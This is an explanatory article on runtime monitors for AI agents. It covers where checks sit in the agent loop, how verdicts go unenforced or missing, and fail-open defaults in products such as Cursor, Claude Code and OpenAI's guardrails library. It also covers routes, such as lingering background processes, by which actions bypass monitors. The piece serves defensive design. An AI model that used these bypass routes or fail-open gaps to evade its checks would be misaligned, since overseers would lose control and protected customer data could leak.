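# How runtime monitors for AI agents fail, and when their failure exposes data

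## What a runtime monitor does and what counts as its failure

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or issuing a refund, and carries them out through tools. A runtime monitor is a component that inspects an agent's inputs, tool calls or outputs while the agent is in use and returns a decision on each, such as "allow" or "block". Vendors often sell it as a guardrail or a content filter. Companies use monitors partly to keep protected data, such as account numbers or medical details, from people who have no right to it.

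Monitors are software and can break, but a broken monitor doesn't expose data by itself. Protected data get out when the program around the monitor releases the item being checked anyway, or when the monitor passes on what it has read.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, describes a runtime monitor's job as tracking an agent's behaviour during a run, flagging anomalies, and then halting the run or calling in a person. It lists sending communications as irreversible, along with financial transactions and deleting data. Nobody can take back a reply once a stranger has read it, so a great deal depends on at what point the monitor checks it and what happens before the check returns a result.

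### The agent's cycle and the places to check it

In a hypothetical example, a customer-support agent drafts 10,000 replies a day, and 200 of them (2%) contain another customer's account number. A monitor on the agent's output should catch those 200 drafts before the agent sends them.

When a customer writes a message, the harness combines it with the company's instructions and passes the text to the model. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs its tool calls and applies the rules. The model answers with either a finished reply or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to run an operation such as searching the ticket database. If the model requests a search, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a finished reply, which the harness sends to the customer. The stray account number can enter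 the reply if the search returns an old ticket that quotes somebody else's account and the model copies the number into its draft.

A monitor can sit at four points in this loop:

- At the user input, it inspects the customer's message before the model reads it.
- At retrieved text and tool results, it inspects what comes back from a search or a database. Here it could remove the stray number before the model has a chance to copy it.
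- At the tool-call arguments, it inspects what the agent is about to hand to a tool, such as the recipient and body of an email.
- At the final output, it inspects the finished reply.

Microsoft offers the same four points in Foundry, its platform for building agents, though it still labels guardrails for agents a preview feature. Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, an open format for writing such checks, has eight points, adding the start and end of a session and the moments just before and after each model call.

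A monitor at one of these points does not guarantee monitoring at the others. In Foundry, a guardrail on an agent replaces the guardrail on its underlying model, and in Microsoft's worked example, the resulting setup scans user input and final output but not the tool traffic between them. OpenAI's developer guide *Guardrails and human review* similarly warns that when a program chains several agents, input checks run only for the first agent, output checks only for the agent that produces the final answer, and tool checks only on the function tools they are attached to.

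### Kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor is a set of pattern rules, which compare text with fixed forms, such as a run of digits in the format of an account number. These rules are predictable and take little compute, but they miss whatever their writer did not foresee. A more basic problem with the support agent is that many good replies contain the customer's own account number, and a rule that checks only the format cannot distinguish it from someone else's.

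Trained classifiers are models that have learned from labelled examples to categorize or score text. Foundry uses them and lets the developer choose the severity at which it flags an item in categories such as violence. According to Microsoft's specification, classifiers also often receive isolated text, without the tool that is about to run or the labels on the data.

A language model can also act as a judge, which reads an item, often with the conversation around it, and gives an opinion in words that the harness then has to interpret. According to *Tether* (2026), many harnesses in production use such a judge to review commands before they run. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), the judge reads the whole dialogue and the written policy before any tool call that changes something, then returns a pass or a block with a note on what is missing. Calls that only read data skip the judge. This makes sense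 if the aim is to prevent unauthorised bookings, but it would leave a gap in data protection, because the other customer's account number entered the conversation through a read.

Policy engines apply written rules to structured facts, such as the tool being called, the recipient and the label on the data. In the example that accompanies Microsoft's specification, the engine blocks an email agent from writing to any address outside the company. *NOMOS* (2026) compared a policy compiled into code with a language-model judge over 250 simulated tasks. The judge needed 347 model calls, one for each decision that would change something, while the compiled policy needed none and took about 3 microseconds per decision. Task success did not differ significantly between the two.

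*SOCpilot* (2026), a system for responding to security incidents, favors rules because they are easier to audit. A policy engine gives the same answer for the same input and records the violation, whereas a judge adds a second unpredictable decision that someone also has to check. But policy engines need structured input. A tool call has named arguments, while a free-text reply has no field identifying a number as someone else's, so a classifier or judge would probably have to supply that fact before a policy engine could check the support agent's drafts.

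Many systems mix these kinds of monitor. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which guards software-engineering agents, first checks requests against a prepared profile of permitted operations and uses a language model only for those the profile doesn't cover. Mixing them does not remove mistakes. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, reports that output guardrails both miss problems and raise false alarms because the criteria for what is safe are unclear.

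### Giving a verdict and enforcing it

For each item it checks, the monitor returns a verdict: allow, block, redact (remove the offending part), or refer to a person. The verdict takes effect only when code at some place in the harness, called the enforcement point, reads it and releases or stops the item. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the enforcement point between the agent and every tool, and leaves the decision to a separate policy engine. Similarly, in Microsoft's specification, the engine returns a decision and the program that hosts the agent has to carry it out.

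OpenAI's guide gives a code example of this with a customer-support agent. The check is a small second agent that returns true or false. If it returns true, the library blocks the request by raising an exception, an error that interrupts the program until a handler catches it. The developer writes the handler, a few lines of code that determine what the program does next. In this example, the handler reports that the guardrail blocked the request.

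Those few lines deserve as much attention as the monitor. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced 917 language model outputs through the code of 40 popular open-source agentic systems. They found that 48% of the outputs steered the program or ran as code, and that 73% of those were never shown to a person. Their example of a weak check is in STORM, an open-source research assistant, which asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and requests exactly "Yes." or "No." The code looks only for a reply that begins with "No", so it treats any other reply as approval, including a refusal to answer. Across the 40 systems, 82% of the places where the code calls a model had checks before and after the call, but only 5.3% met every constraint that the researchers thought the call needed. The researchers derived these constraints themselves, with language models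 doing the first pass and human reviewers correcting it, so the 5.3% figure is better evidence that the gap is wide than of its exact size.

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, expresses this as a formula. The probability of stopping an attack is p_d × p_e, where p_d is the probability that a check flags the attack and p_e is the probability that the harness halts once it has the flag. If p_e is zero, no attack is stopped, however good the check is. If the support agent's monitor recognises 95% of the bad drafts but the harness only logs the verdicts, all 200 will still be sent.

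Wang inspected five agent frameworks and found that all of them treated the result of their self-critique step as advice. He then kept the same checker and changed only whether a flag aborted the run. With enforcement, the share of successful attacks in the pooled set fell from 48.3% to 10.8%. This is a single-author preprint, and its formula is too simple for its data. The formula predicts that nearly every attack succeeds without enforcement, but fewer than half did, so something else was stopping the rest. The drop is still hard to explain by anything other than enforcement.

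### The reference monitor as a yardstick

Computer security had a standard for monitors of this kind long before there were AI agents. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different clearances could share one computer, even if one of them was malicious. Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what the user may do. The report set three requirements for it.

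A runtime monitor must be tamper-proof, since a check that someone can alter can't be relied on. It must always be invoked. Any program that may skip the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. The monitor must also be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) adds that the testing should be exhaustive if necessary.

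The report applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system of the day. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which made it a reference monitor of sorts. But programs called on the operating system for jobs such as input and output, and most of the operating system ran in a privileged state with the checking switched off, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system itself did not qualify as a reference monitor either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

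Designers of current agent monitors still claim the same three properties. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes ARM, a monitor that sits as the only proxy between the model's client and the tool server, runs in a separate process that the agent can't modify, and makes decisions using four layers of deterministic rules. ARM is always invoked only if there is no other path to the tools, which the paper assumes. Real harnesses tend to have other paths. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's action can take effect, and sorted actions into checked, bypassed and prevented. By their analysis, five of the 15 routes bypass every arrangement except checks in the operating system's kernel, the innermost part that handles all access to hardware. One such route is a process that keeps running in the background after its tool call has returned. Their test workload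 exercised only four of the 15 routes, so their findings on the other 11 rest on reasoning from the design.

Moving the monitor into the kernel gives it much wider coverage, but Toyoda and colleagues note that kernel records contain no message content. That would be a poor tradeoff for the support agent, because a monitor that records every outgoing connection but none of the text cannot detect an account number. *Kairos* (2026) tries to avoid this tradeoff by isolating the agent so that all its incoming and outgoing traffic must cross one monitored boundary.

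The size requirement is the hardest for current monitors to meet. In 1972, 200,000 instructions were already too many to test completely, so a judge built on a language model with billions of parameters can't meet it. Small rule engines can come close. *Agenra* (2026) checks tool calls with a core that has mathematical proofs. The proofs cover whether the core follows its policy, but the core still can't enforce a rule that someone forgot to write.

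The three requirements also don't ensure that the monitor answers, which matters a lot for monitors of agents. Anderson assumed hardware that works properly or tolerates faults, and judged from experience that faults had little effect on security apart from a few isolated incidents. A monitor for an agent may be a separate service across a network, or another language model, and either can have outages and delays. The harness can therefore call the monitor every time and still get no answer. The requirements also set no deadline for the answer and no limit on what the monitor does with the text it has read.

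### Six failures

*No verdict* means that the harness calls the monitor but gets no usable result, because the monitor crashes, times out, or returns text that the harness can't interpret. The harness then releases the draft if it is fail-open and holds it back if it is fail-closed.

A *late verdict* is valid and correct but arrives after the reply has been sent. This can happen by design. Under OpenAI's guide, developers can run an input check in parallel with the agent when speed matters more. *AgentBouncer* makes the same distinction between mediating an action before it happens and observing it to react afterwards.

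In a *verdict not enforced*, the case Wang measured, the monitor returns "block" in time and the log records it, but the harness sends the draft anyway.

*Data never inspected* covers everything that takes a route without a monitor. Suppose the support agent sends some answers through an email tool, but the company monitors only the final output. The account number then leaves in a tool-call argument, even though the monitor is working correctly.

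A *wrong verdict* occurs when the monitor reads the whole draft but misjudges it, for example by returning "allow" when the draft includes the account number. The monitor can also wrongly block a harmless draft, which prevents the company from sending the reply but exposes nothing.

The last failure is *disclosure by the monitor itself*. The monitor has to read the data, and it may copy the whole draft into a log that outside contractors can open, or quote the account number in an error message. *Causality Laundering* deals with a subtler form, in which the refusal of a tool call reveals information about what lies behind it.

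An incident can involve more than one of these failures, so it helps to check, in order, whether the item reached the monitor, whether the monitor returned a usable verdict, whether the verdict was right, whether it came in time, and whether the harness acted on it. Disclosure by the monitor is separate from this sequence because it can happen even when every step succeeds.

### When a failure becomes an exposure

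Exposure means that protected data reach a person, system or store not authorised to have them. It requires four conditions: the item contained the data, the item or a copy of it left, no later barrier stopped it (such as a second filter on outgoing mail), and the recipient was not authorised to have the data. If any of these is missing, no data are exposed, even if the monitor failed badly.

For the support agent this gives a small calculation:

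exposures per day = 10,000 × 0.02 × r × s × u

r is the share of the 200 bad drafts that get past the monitor and the harness, s is the share of those that no later barrier stops, and u is the share of what remains that reaches someone unauthorised. With no monitor and no other barrier, all three are 1 and the company exposes 200 account numbers a day. If the monitor and the harness together stop 95% of the bad drafts, r is 0.05 and the figure falls to 10. If a second filter catches half of those, s is 0.5 and the figure falls to 5. u stays close to 1 because a bad draft by definition contains another customer's account number, though the recipient may occasionally be a spouse with rights to the same account.

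A harness can block a draft and still save a copy in a debugging record. If people who aren't authorized to see the data can read that record, the data are exposed even though no reply was sent. The formula counts only replies, so a company would have to count such copies separately.

Applying the 2% rate to the drafts a monitor fails to check also assumes that failures strike at random, which may not be true. A long draft that quotes several old tickets probably takes longer to check and is also more likely to contain someone else's details, so a monitor that times out on long drafts would fail more often on the dangerous ones. If failures are random and the monitor gives no verdict on 100 drafts, a harness that releases them exposes about two account numbers, while one that holds them exposes none but keeps 98 customers waiting for replies that had nothing wrong with them.

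## When the monitor gives no verdict

Sometimes the support agent's monitor returns nothing the harness can use as a verdict. The harness must then either send the draft or hold it back.

A fail-open harness sends the draft, and a fail-closed one holds it. Both terms describe the harness because a crashed monitor can't send or hold anything. The same harness can be fail-closed for one kind of failure and fail-open for another, such as holding a draft when the monitor times out but sending it when the monitor's reply is garbled.

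If the draft contains another customer's account number, this default determines whether the number gets out, unless a second filter stands behind the harness.

### Seven ways to get no verdict

The most ordinary cause is a timeout. The developer sets a time limit for the check, and the harness gives up on the check once the limit has passed. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, supports hooks, which are scripts or other checks that the harness runs at set points, such as just before a command. The examples in Cursor's *Hooks* use limits of 10 and 30 seconds. Armadillo's *Claude Code Hooks*, an unofficial summary of how hooks work in Anthropic's coding agent, gives a default of 600 seconds for hooks that call a web service. Short limits lead to more missing verdicts, but long ones let a stuck monitor hold up the agent for minutes.

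A monitor that runs as a separate service can also be unreachable because the service or the network is down. After several failed calls in a row, some programs stop calling the service for a while. This is called a circuit breaker. cdot65's *Design Decisions* describes a plugin that sends a coding agent's prompts and responses to an outside scanning service. While the circuit breaker is blocking calls, the plugin lets everything through. With this design, the agent can go unchecked for some time after the service recovers.

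The harness also gets no verdict when a quota runs out, even though the service is working. Many services limit how many checks a customer can make per minute or per month. Past that limit, the service immediately returns an error code instead of a verdict. The support agent is most likely to hit a per-minute limit when the most drafts are going out.

Sometimes the call to the monitor succeeds but the reply is empty, and products handle this differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a hook that finishes normally without output has reported no decision. Anthropic notes that this doesn't approve the tool call, which still goes through the agent's ordinary permission checks. Cursor seems to have changed its rule. In the bug report *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, a user wants the behaviour of older versions back, which treated a null reply (a value that stands for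 "nothing") as permission. The user reports that a version built in May 2026 blocks the action instead.

The harness may also be unable to parse the monitor's reply. Harnesses usually expect a fixed format such as JSON, and a misplaced character can make the whole reply unreadable. In *beforeShellExecution hook*, another Cursor user described a hook they had written to stop the agent from pushing code to a shared repository. The hook matched the command and returned a denial, but the denial wasn't valid JSON, so Cursor ran the command anyway. The response on Cursor's forum acknowledged the problem and called failing open "the wrong default" for security hooks.

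A missing policy is harder to notice. The monitor runs normally but has no rules to apply, perhaps because nobody wrote any for this tool or the program couldn't find the configuration file. A language-model judge with an empty policy may well return "allow", since the draft doesn't break any rule, and the harness then receives output that looks exactly like a real verdict.

Finally, the monitor can crash. Whether the agent then goes ahead may depend on the exit code, a number that a script returns when it ends. According to Anthropic's July 2025 documentation, Claude Code treats 0 as success, blocks the action on 2, and treats any other number as a non-blocking error, so the agent continues. Cursor does the same by default. A script that crashes typically returns 1, so the action goes through. The same happens if a developer uses 1 to signal a refusal, as many command-line programs do.

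These causes also differ in how long they last. A timeout may affect a single draft, while an outage affects every draft for minutes or hours. A missing policy or a misspelled setting affects every draft until somebody notices.

### How a harness becomes fail-open by accident

A developer does not have to decide that unchecked drafts should go out. It's enough to handle the error in a way that would be sensible almost anywhere else:

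```
blocked = false
try:
    blocked = monitor.flags(draft)
except error:
    log(error)
if not blocked:
    send(draft)
```

The first line sets `blocked` to false. The program then calls the monitor, which should replace that value with its verdict, true or false. If the monitor times out or crashes, the call raises an exception, and the handler only logs the error. The program continues to the last two lines with `blocked` still false, so the harness sends the draft.

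This code fails open because of the starting value on the first line, not because of an explicit rule, and the developer may have set that value only because the program needed one. Starting with true would make the code fail closed. The code would pass the tests a developer is most likely to run, because it sends a clean draft and stops a bad one. Only a test that deliberately breaks the monitor would reveal the problem.

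Logging the error and carrying on is often good practice. If a shop's website can't load its product recommendations, it should still show the rest of the page. A monitor is different because its absence changes what the program is allowed to do next, but the code for calling it looks the same as the code for loading recommendations.

A monitor that handles exceptions safely can still fail open when the model returns something unexpected. The research assistant STORM rejects the user's topic if the call to the model raises an error, but its check looks only for a leading "No", so it accepts the topic if an unexpected reply begins any other way.

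### Fail-open handling in 40 open-source agents

The best evidence on how common this is comes from the October 2026 study by Weng and colleagues. They examined 496 call sites in 40 agents. A call site is a place in the code where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. Each agent has more than 5,000 stars on GitHub, and together the agents have 13.4 million lines of code.

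The researchers first had to work out which checks were missing. Reading the code shows the checks that exist, but a missing check leaves no trace. They therefore needed an independent list of what each call site ought to check, and they built it with four language-model agents working in isolation from each other:

- A specification agent read the code and described what the call has to achieve, leaving out how the program currently does it.
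- A derivation agent saw only this description and listed the constraints that the call needs, such as that the model may choose only from the tools on offer. It had to back each constraint with an example of a failure that could happen without it, and it could not include a constraint that would reject legitimate replies.
- An extraction agent saw only the code and listed the constraints that the program enforces.
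- A comparison agent matched the two lists and marked each expected constraint as satisfied, partly covered, misplaced, missing or contradicted by the code.

Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making 17,428 judgments in all. Two of them labelled items independently, and the third settled their disagreements. The people who reviewed the expected constraints didn't see the code either, so they were less likely to repeat its omissions.

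The code fell short on 63% of the 2,699 expected constraints. Usually some check existed, but it covered only certain values or certain paths through the program. So although 82% of call sites have checks on both sides of the call, only 5.3% meet every constraint. That measure is strict, since a single incomplete check fails a site, but the median site satisfies only one third of its constraints.

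Checks on the model's reply have the worst results, with 72% of the expected constraints unmet. Much of the code that developers do write at this point is meant to keep the agent running. Weng and colleagues counted 557 constraints that extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that check whether a value belongs to a permitted set or range. Code written with these priorities can easily end up failing open.

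The researchers found 146 gaps of this kind at 128 call sites, in 30 of the 40 systems. They counted any place where the program should reject an invalid reply but instead fills in a default or passes the failure on as a normal result. Such a gap doesn't necessarily let data out, because the default can be harmless. In JARVIS, a general-purpose assistant, a reply without a "yes" leads to no tool call, which would be a cautious choice for a monitor. Most of the 496 call sites also aren't monitors. Only 50, in 17 systems, ask a model to classify or score something and then use the answer to steer the program. The count is good evidence that the habit is common, but it doesn't measure how likely a particular company's monitor is to fail open.

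Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, has a monitor that allows a tool call when it gets no verdict. Users can switch on a policy check, which asks a model whether a proposed tool call complies with a security policy. The model has to answer allow, deny or ask the user. If the tool has no policy, the code submits an empty one. If the request fails, or the reply is empty or doesn't parse, the code returns "allow". Five of the function's six exit paths allow the call, and the check can deny it only after receiving a reply that parses.

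Gemini CLI also has two later guards that fail closed when a check raises an error. They would have caught these failures, but the policy check has already converted each one into an ordinary "allow", so no error reaches them. This is arguably a bigger problem than a fail-open default at the last step, because no later code can distinguish a converted failure from a real approval.

Skyvern, an agent that operates a web browser, has a different defect with a similar result. In the researchers' tests, its policy engine denied a click in every run, but the code that carries out clicks never read the decision. The unwanted action went through in four of five runs, and in the fifth a flag on a link to another site stopped it. Strictly, the verdict was unenforced rather than missing, since the engine returned it on time, but the click code ran as if there were none. A fail-closed setting wouldn't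 help, because there is no failure to trigger it.

The study also gives good reason not to overrate the risk of fail-open handling. For each of the 1,697 gaps, the researchers traced where a bad reply could go and whether it could cause harm. They excluded 83%, for instance because a later check would catch the bad value or because no code used it. Of the 146 fail-open gaps, 23 were technically exploitable, meaning a harmful value could get through at that point. Enforcing the missing constraint would have made no difference to the attack in 22 of those 23 cases, and would only have narrowed it in the other. The constraint mattered far more where a program runs an action without checking that the action was on offer. Enforcing it there would have stopped or narrowed the attack in 23 of 26 exploitable cases.

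So a developer who wants to stop attacks on an agent should probably fix unvalidated actions first. We can learn much less from the result about accidental exposure. The researchers looked for harm from a bad reply, whether caused by an attacker or a model's mistake, but a monitor that is down produces no reply. They also excluded gaps that an agent reaches only in a non-default configuration. This would presumably exclude the policy check in Gemini CLI, even though people who turn on such a check think they have something to protect. The support agent can expose an account number without an attacker, because the number is already in the draft when the monitor fails.

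The researchers also tested repairs. They grouped the gaps that contributed to an attack into 60 mechanisms and triggered 38 of them, using one substitute model for the tests that needed one. For each of the 38, they wrote the smallest patch that would enforce the missing constraint. The patches, which ranged from 1 to 366 lines, stopped the original attack in all 38 cases and a variation on it in 35. Weng and colleagues judged that the patches completely closed 23 mechanisms but left some risk in the other 15, for example because a full repair would require judging meaning, which a fixed rule can't do. The existing unit tests could run for 19 of the patched mechanisms, and they all still passed.

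Most of these gaps could be fixed without a redesign, which is encouraging for anyone repairing an existing agent. But the patches addressed at most one fail-open gap, so the results can't show how much data a fail-closed rule would protect.

### What products do by default

A monitor that a company buys or downloads comes with a default, chosen by its developer, for what happens when there is no verdict. Most products whose documentation covers this fail open by default.

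Microsoft runs a content filter alongside the models it hosts on Azure, its cloud platform. The October 2024 version of Microsoft's *Content filtering* warned that if the filter is down or can't finish in time, "your request will still complete without content filtering", and the November 2025 version kept the same wording. This filter mainly looks for categories such as hate and violence, so it wouldn't have found the stray account number even when it was working. But the way it reports the failure would be a problem for any monitor.

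When the filter flags a prompt, the request fails with an obvious error. When the filter doesn't run, the response arrives with the code 200, which means success. In Microsoft's example, the field that would normally show that the filter had removed something has an ordinary value. The only sign of trouble is an error object in the filter's results, with the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check for that object. A harness that holds back every reply containing it would fail closed, but one that checks only for blocked replies would send the unchecked ones.

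OpenAI's open-source guardrails library also lets the program continue by default when a guardrail fails to execute. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, the library returns a result in which the guardrail hasn't been triggered. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors` to true makes it raise an exception instead. OpenAI's *TypeScript Quickstart* gives the same default for the TypeScript version. A detected violation, however, stops the program by default, as OpenAI's *Tripwires* explains. A developer who tests the library with a forbidden message will see it block the message and may reasonably assume that it also blocks when a guardrail fails to run.

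OpenAI calls the default mode "fail-safe" and the strict alternative "fail-secure", which can be confusing. Engineers usually call a device fail-safe if it goes into a harmless state when it breaks, such as a train whose brakes come on when the air pressure drops. In OpenAI's library, the term means that the program keeps going when a check fails to run. The sample configuration in the same guide includes a check for email addresses and phone numbers in the model's output. If that check failed to run under the default setting, the library would let the reply through with any phone numbers still in it.

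The software security company Mend has a guardrails library with the same setting, default and labels. Mend's *Error handling* tells developers to check a separate flag, `execution_failed`, if they want to react when a check didn't run. According to Mend's *Enforcement*, the library by default returns a violation as a result instead of raising an exception. An application that uses the defaults and never reads the results will therefore send a draft whether the check passed it, flagged it or crashed.

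Hooks in coding agents also usually fail open. According to the guide *Agentic Software Engineering*, hooks generally work this way, and the agent continues if a hook returns an error, loses its network connection or times out. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* lists several kinds of hook, including local scripts, calls to web services and prompts to a language model, so a single agent can encounter most of the causes of a missing verdict.

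If a monitoring hook in Cursor crashes, times out or returns invalid JSON, Cursor lets the action through unless the user has set `failClosed` to true. This applies to shell commands, file reads, and calls to outside tools over the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The data risk is clearest with file reads. Cursor offers a hook that can keep sensitive files from going to the model, but if that hook crashes, Cursor logs the failure and lets the agent read the file. The contents may then reach the company that runs the model before anyone has written a reply or sent an email. Cursor recommends turning on `failClosed` for security-critical hooks on outside tools.

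In Cursor, even a valid verdict from a hook can also have no effect. A hook that runs before a tool call can return "ask", which should refer the decision to a person. Cursor accepts this answer but doesn't currently enforce it. When the agent tries to start a second agent to help it, Cursor treats "ask" as a denial.

Claude Code has a similar default to Cursor's. For hooks that call a web service, Armadillo's summary from March 2026 lists failed connections, timeouts and any response outside the "success" range as non-blocking. To block an action, the service has to respond successfully and put the denial in the body of its reply, so a monitor that returns the standard web error code for "forbidden" would not block the action. More recently, claude.nagdy.me, another unofficial guide, described a newer setting, `onFailure`, that lets the user choose whether a failed hook blocks the action,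 but the default on most events is still to continue.

"Continue" in a coding agent doesn't always mean that the action happens. The agent may still ask the user for permission or apply other rules, as Claude Code does when a hook returns no decision. A fail-open hook exposes data only if these later checks also allow the action. They offer some protection when a person is there to respond, but much less when the agent runs unattended or the user has told it to stop asking.

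Making a product fail closed can require changing more than one setting. DefenseClaw, Cisco's security tool for agents, has two, and both are set to fail open by default. According to Cisco's *Fail modes*, one covers malformed or incomplete replies and error codes in the 400s, which normally include the code for an exhausted quota. The other covers a gateway that is unreachable or returns a server error. If an administrator changes only the first, the harness will still fail open during an outage, which is probably the case the administrator meant to prevent.

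Some products do fail closed. The developer of the coding plugin with the circuit breaker, who publishes as cdot65, has written another plugin that uses the same scanning service. According to cdot65's *Fail Modes Guide*, this one blocks by default after an API error, timeout or network problem. If a scan of an outgoing message fails, the user gets a short apology instead of the reply. cdot65 defends the opposite default for the coding plugin, arguing that infrastructure trouble shouldn't interrupt a programmer's work and that "security scanning is a guardrail, not a gate". Since both plugins share a developer and a scanning service, the different defaults must come from a judgment about whether it is worse to interrupt the user or to let unscanned content through.

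The fail-closed plugin also won't start with fail-closed switched on if the user has chosen a mode in which the model decides whether to request a scan. This restriction is worth copying because a fail-closed rule acts only when a scan fails. If the model never requests a scan, none can fail, and the item goes out unchecked even though fail-closed is on.

Arcjet, which sells security tools to developers, uses both defaults in one product. Its wrapper around an agent's tools fails closed, denying a call when the rules can't run. Its checking function, when called directly, fails open. Arcjet warns that an "allow" from this function doesn't prove that the rules ran, so the developer has to call a second function to find out. Arcjet is describing its own product, but the warning goes against its interest. It also applies to any fail-open monitor that reports its failures as approvals.

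### What an outage costs the support agent

The cost of a missing verdict is easy to estimate for the support agent. Suppose that no second filter catches what the harness sends and that every stray account number goes to someone with no right to it. If the harness fails open, then:

exposures per day = 10,000 × q × b

q is the share of drafts that get no verdict, and b is the share of those drafts that contain another customer's account number. If the harness fails closed, it exposes nothing by this route and withholds 10,000 × q replies.

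If the monitor is unavailable for 0.5% of 10,000 daily replies, 50 drafts a day get no verdict. If the failures are random, the usual 2% of those drafts, or about one a day, contain an account number. A fail-open harness sends all 50 drafts and leaks that number, while a fail-closed harness prevents the leak by withholding all 50.

But if the monitor mostly times out on long drafts, perhaps 10% of the 50 drafts contain somebody else's number, and five a day leak. Availability is still 99.5%, so a company that looks only at that figure would not see the difference.

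A configuration mistake is much worse. If someone misspells the name of the monitor's model, every check fails and q is 1.

| Why there is no verdict | Drafts without a verdict per day | Share with a stray number | Fail-open: numbers exposed per day | Fail-closed: harmless replies withheld per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 50 | 2% | 1 | 49 |
| Timeouts on long drafts | 50 | 10% | 5 | 45 |
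| Misspelled model name | 10,000 | 2% | 200 | 9,800 |

In the last row, a fail-closed harness stops answering customers, and somebody will notice within minutes. A fail-open harness keeps working as usual while leaking 200 numbers a day, or 1,400 in a week, and the mistake could last until someone reads the error log. Failing closed can also cause problems. In the bug report *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a Cursor user describes how a fail-closed hook that the editor couldn't start left the agent unable to run any commands.

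An average also doesn't show how failures are spread over time. An unavailability of 0.5% could mean 50 scattered failures every day, or one outage of about three and a half hours each month. At a steady rate of replies, that outage would leave 1,500 drafts unchecked, and a fail-open harness would expose about 30 account numbers in one afternoon. Scattered failures would expose the same number over a month, about one a day, but the outage would leave the company with a single incident to investigate and about 30 customers to notify at once.

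A working monitor that stops 95% of bad drafts still lets about ten through a day. Random outages raise that number to about 11, and timeouts on long drafts raise it to about 15. With random outages of this size, most of the bad drafts that get through do so because of wrong verdicts, so making the harness fail closed would stop only about a tenth of them. With timeouts on long drafts, it would stop about a third.

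A company can do this calculation only if its harness records missing verdicts separately from approvals. If the code turns each failure into "allow" before logging it, the day's log will show 10,000 verdicts, and q will appear to be zero.

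## The case for failing closed and what it costs

When the support agent's monitor gives no verdict on a draft, the argument for holding the draft back is short:

1. If the draft contains another customer's account number and the harness sends it, nobody can take the number back.
2. If the harness holds back a harmless draft, somebody can usually send it later.
3. Without a verdict, the harness can't tell which kind of draft it has.

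So the harness should hold the draft. All three premises are mostly true of the support agent, but each has exceptions, and in some of those cases failing closed is a mistake.

### Fail-safe defaults

The rule is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, included it among eight design principles under the name "fail-safe defaults". A system should refuse access unless it finds a condition that permits it. (This is nearly the opposite of what the term means in OpenAI's guardrails library.)

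Their main reason was that mistakes are easier to discover when a system permits only what its rules name. If a programmer forgets a rule in such a system, somebody with a legitimate request is refused and complains. In a system that permits everything except what its rules name, the same omission lets in somebody who should have been refused, and nobody has a reason to report it.

Two recent monitors show that a missing permission can be easier to notice than a missing restriction. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor that refuses any tool call its rules don't permit. In the medical part of the tests, the rules gave the agent no permission to register patients, and it completed only 8 of 2,559 ordinary tasks, a failure that would be hard to miss. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a monitor for robots that take their plans from a language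 model. In an early trial, the monitor let a robot return to its base because the rules omitted the intended condition that the battery be low. The researchers caught the omission because they were testing the monitor under attack. In ordinary use, a robot returning to its base looks normal, so the gap might have lasted much longer.

Current standards mostly agree with Saltzer and Schroeder. MITRE, a US non-profit that maintains a catalogue of software weaknesses, lists failing open as CWE-636, "Not Failing Securely". The entry covers products that respond to an error by falling back to a less secure state when a more secure one is available. OWASP, a foundation for software security, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions", which includes failing open, to the 2025 edition of its Top 10 list of web application risks. If a program hits an error partway through a transaction, OWASP recommends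 undoing the whole transaction and starting again.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives organisations more choice in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. The control "Fail in Known State" requires an organisation to specify the state a component should enter after a failure, but the organisation chooses the state. NIST is stricter about devices that guard a system's boundary, and requires that their failure not lead to an unauthorised release of information. A monitor on an agent's output does much the same job, so a fail-open harness would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

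### Exposures that can be repaired

One objection is that people can repair some exposures. A company can change a leaked password or issue a new account number, and a colleague who receives the wrong file may delete it.

But repair can only limit further harm, not undo what the recipient has already read or done, and some data, such as a patient's diagnosis, can't be replaced. The company also can't repair an exposure it doesn't know about, and a harness that logs failed checks as approvals leaves no sign of it.

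The objection does show that whether the premise holds depends on the data the agent handles. If an agent handles only published product manuals, an unchecked answer can't expose anything confidential, so failing closed doesn't improve confidentiality.

### Refusals that do harm

The claim that somebody can send a withheld item later is weaker, because the delay can itself cause harm. A late answer about a delivery annoys the customer, but someone who has just reported a stolen card may lose money while waiting for a reply.

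Robots provide the clearest cases of how failing closed can cause harm. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, put a layer of checks between an agent and the robot it controls, and their design halts all actions if that layer crashes or stops responding. They concede that this "may itself cause failures in time-critical operations". Freezing is unsafe, for example, when a robot arm is holding something heavy over a person.

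Qin and colleagues also say a layer like theirs is unsuitable for some tasks, such as reflexive collision avoidance, which has to respond faster than an outside check allows. They would leave safety there to the robot's low-level controller or to hardware interlocks. For other tasks, the layer normally adds little delay. In their simulation, the checks before an action almost always took less than a microsecond, and they expect messages between programs on a real robot to add 100 to 500 microseconds per call.

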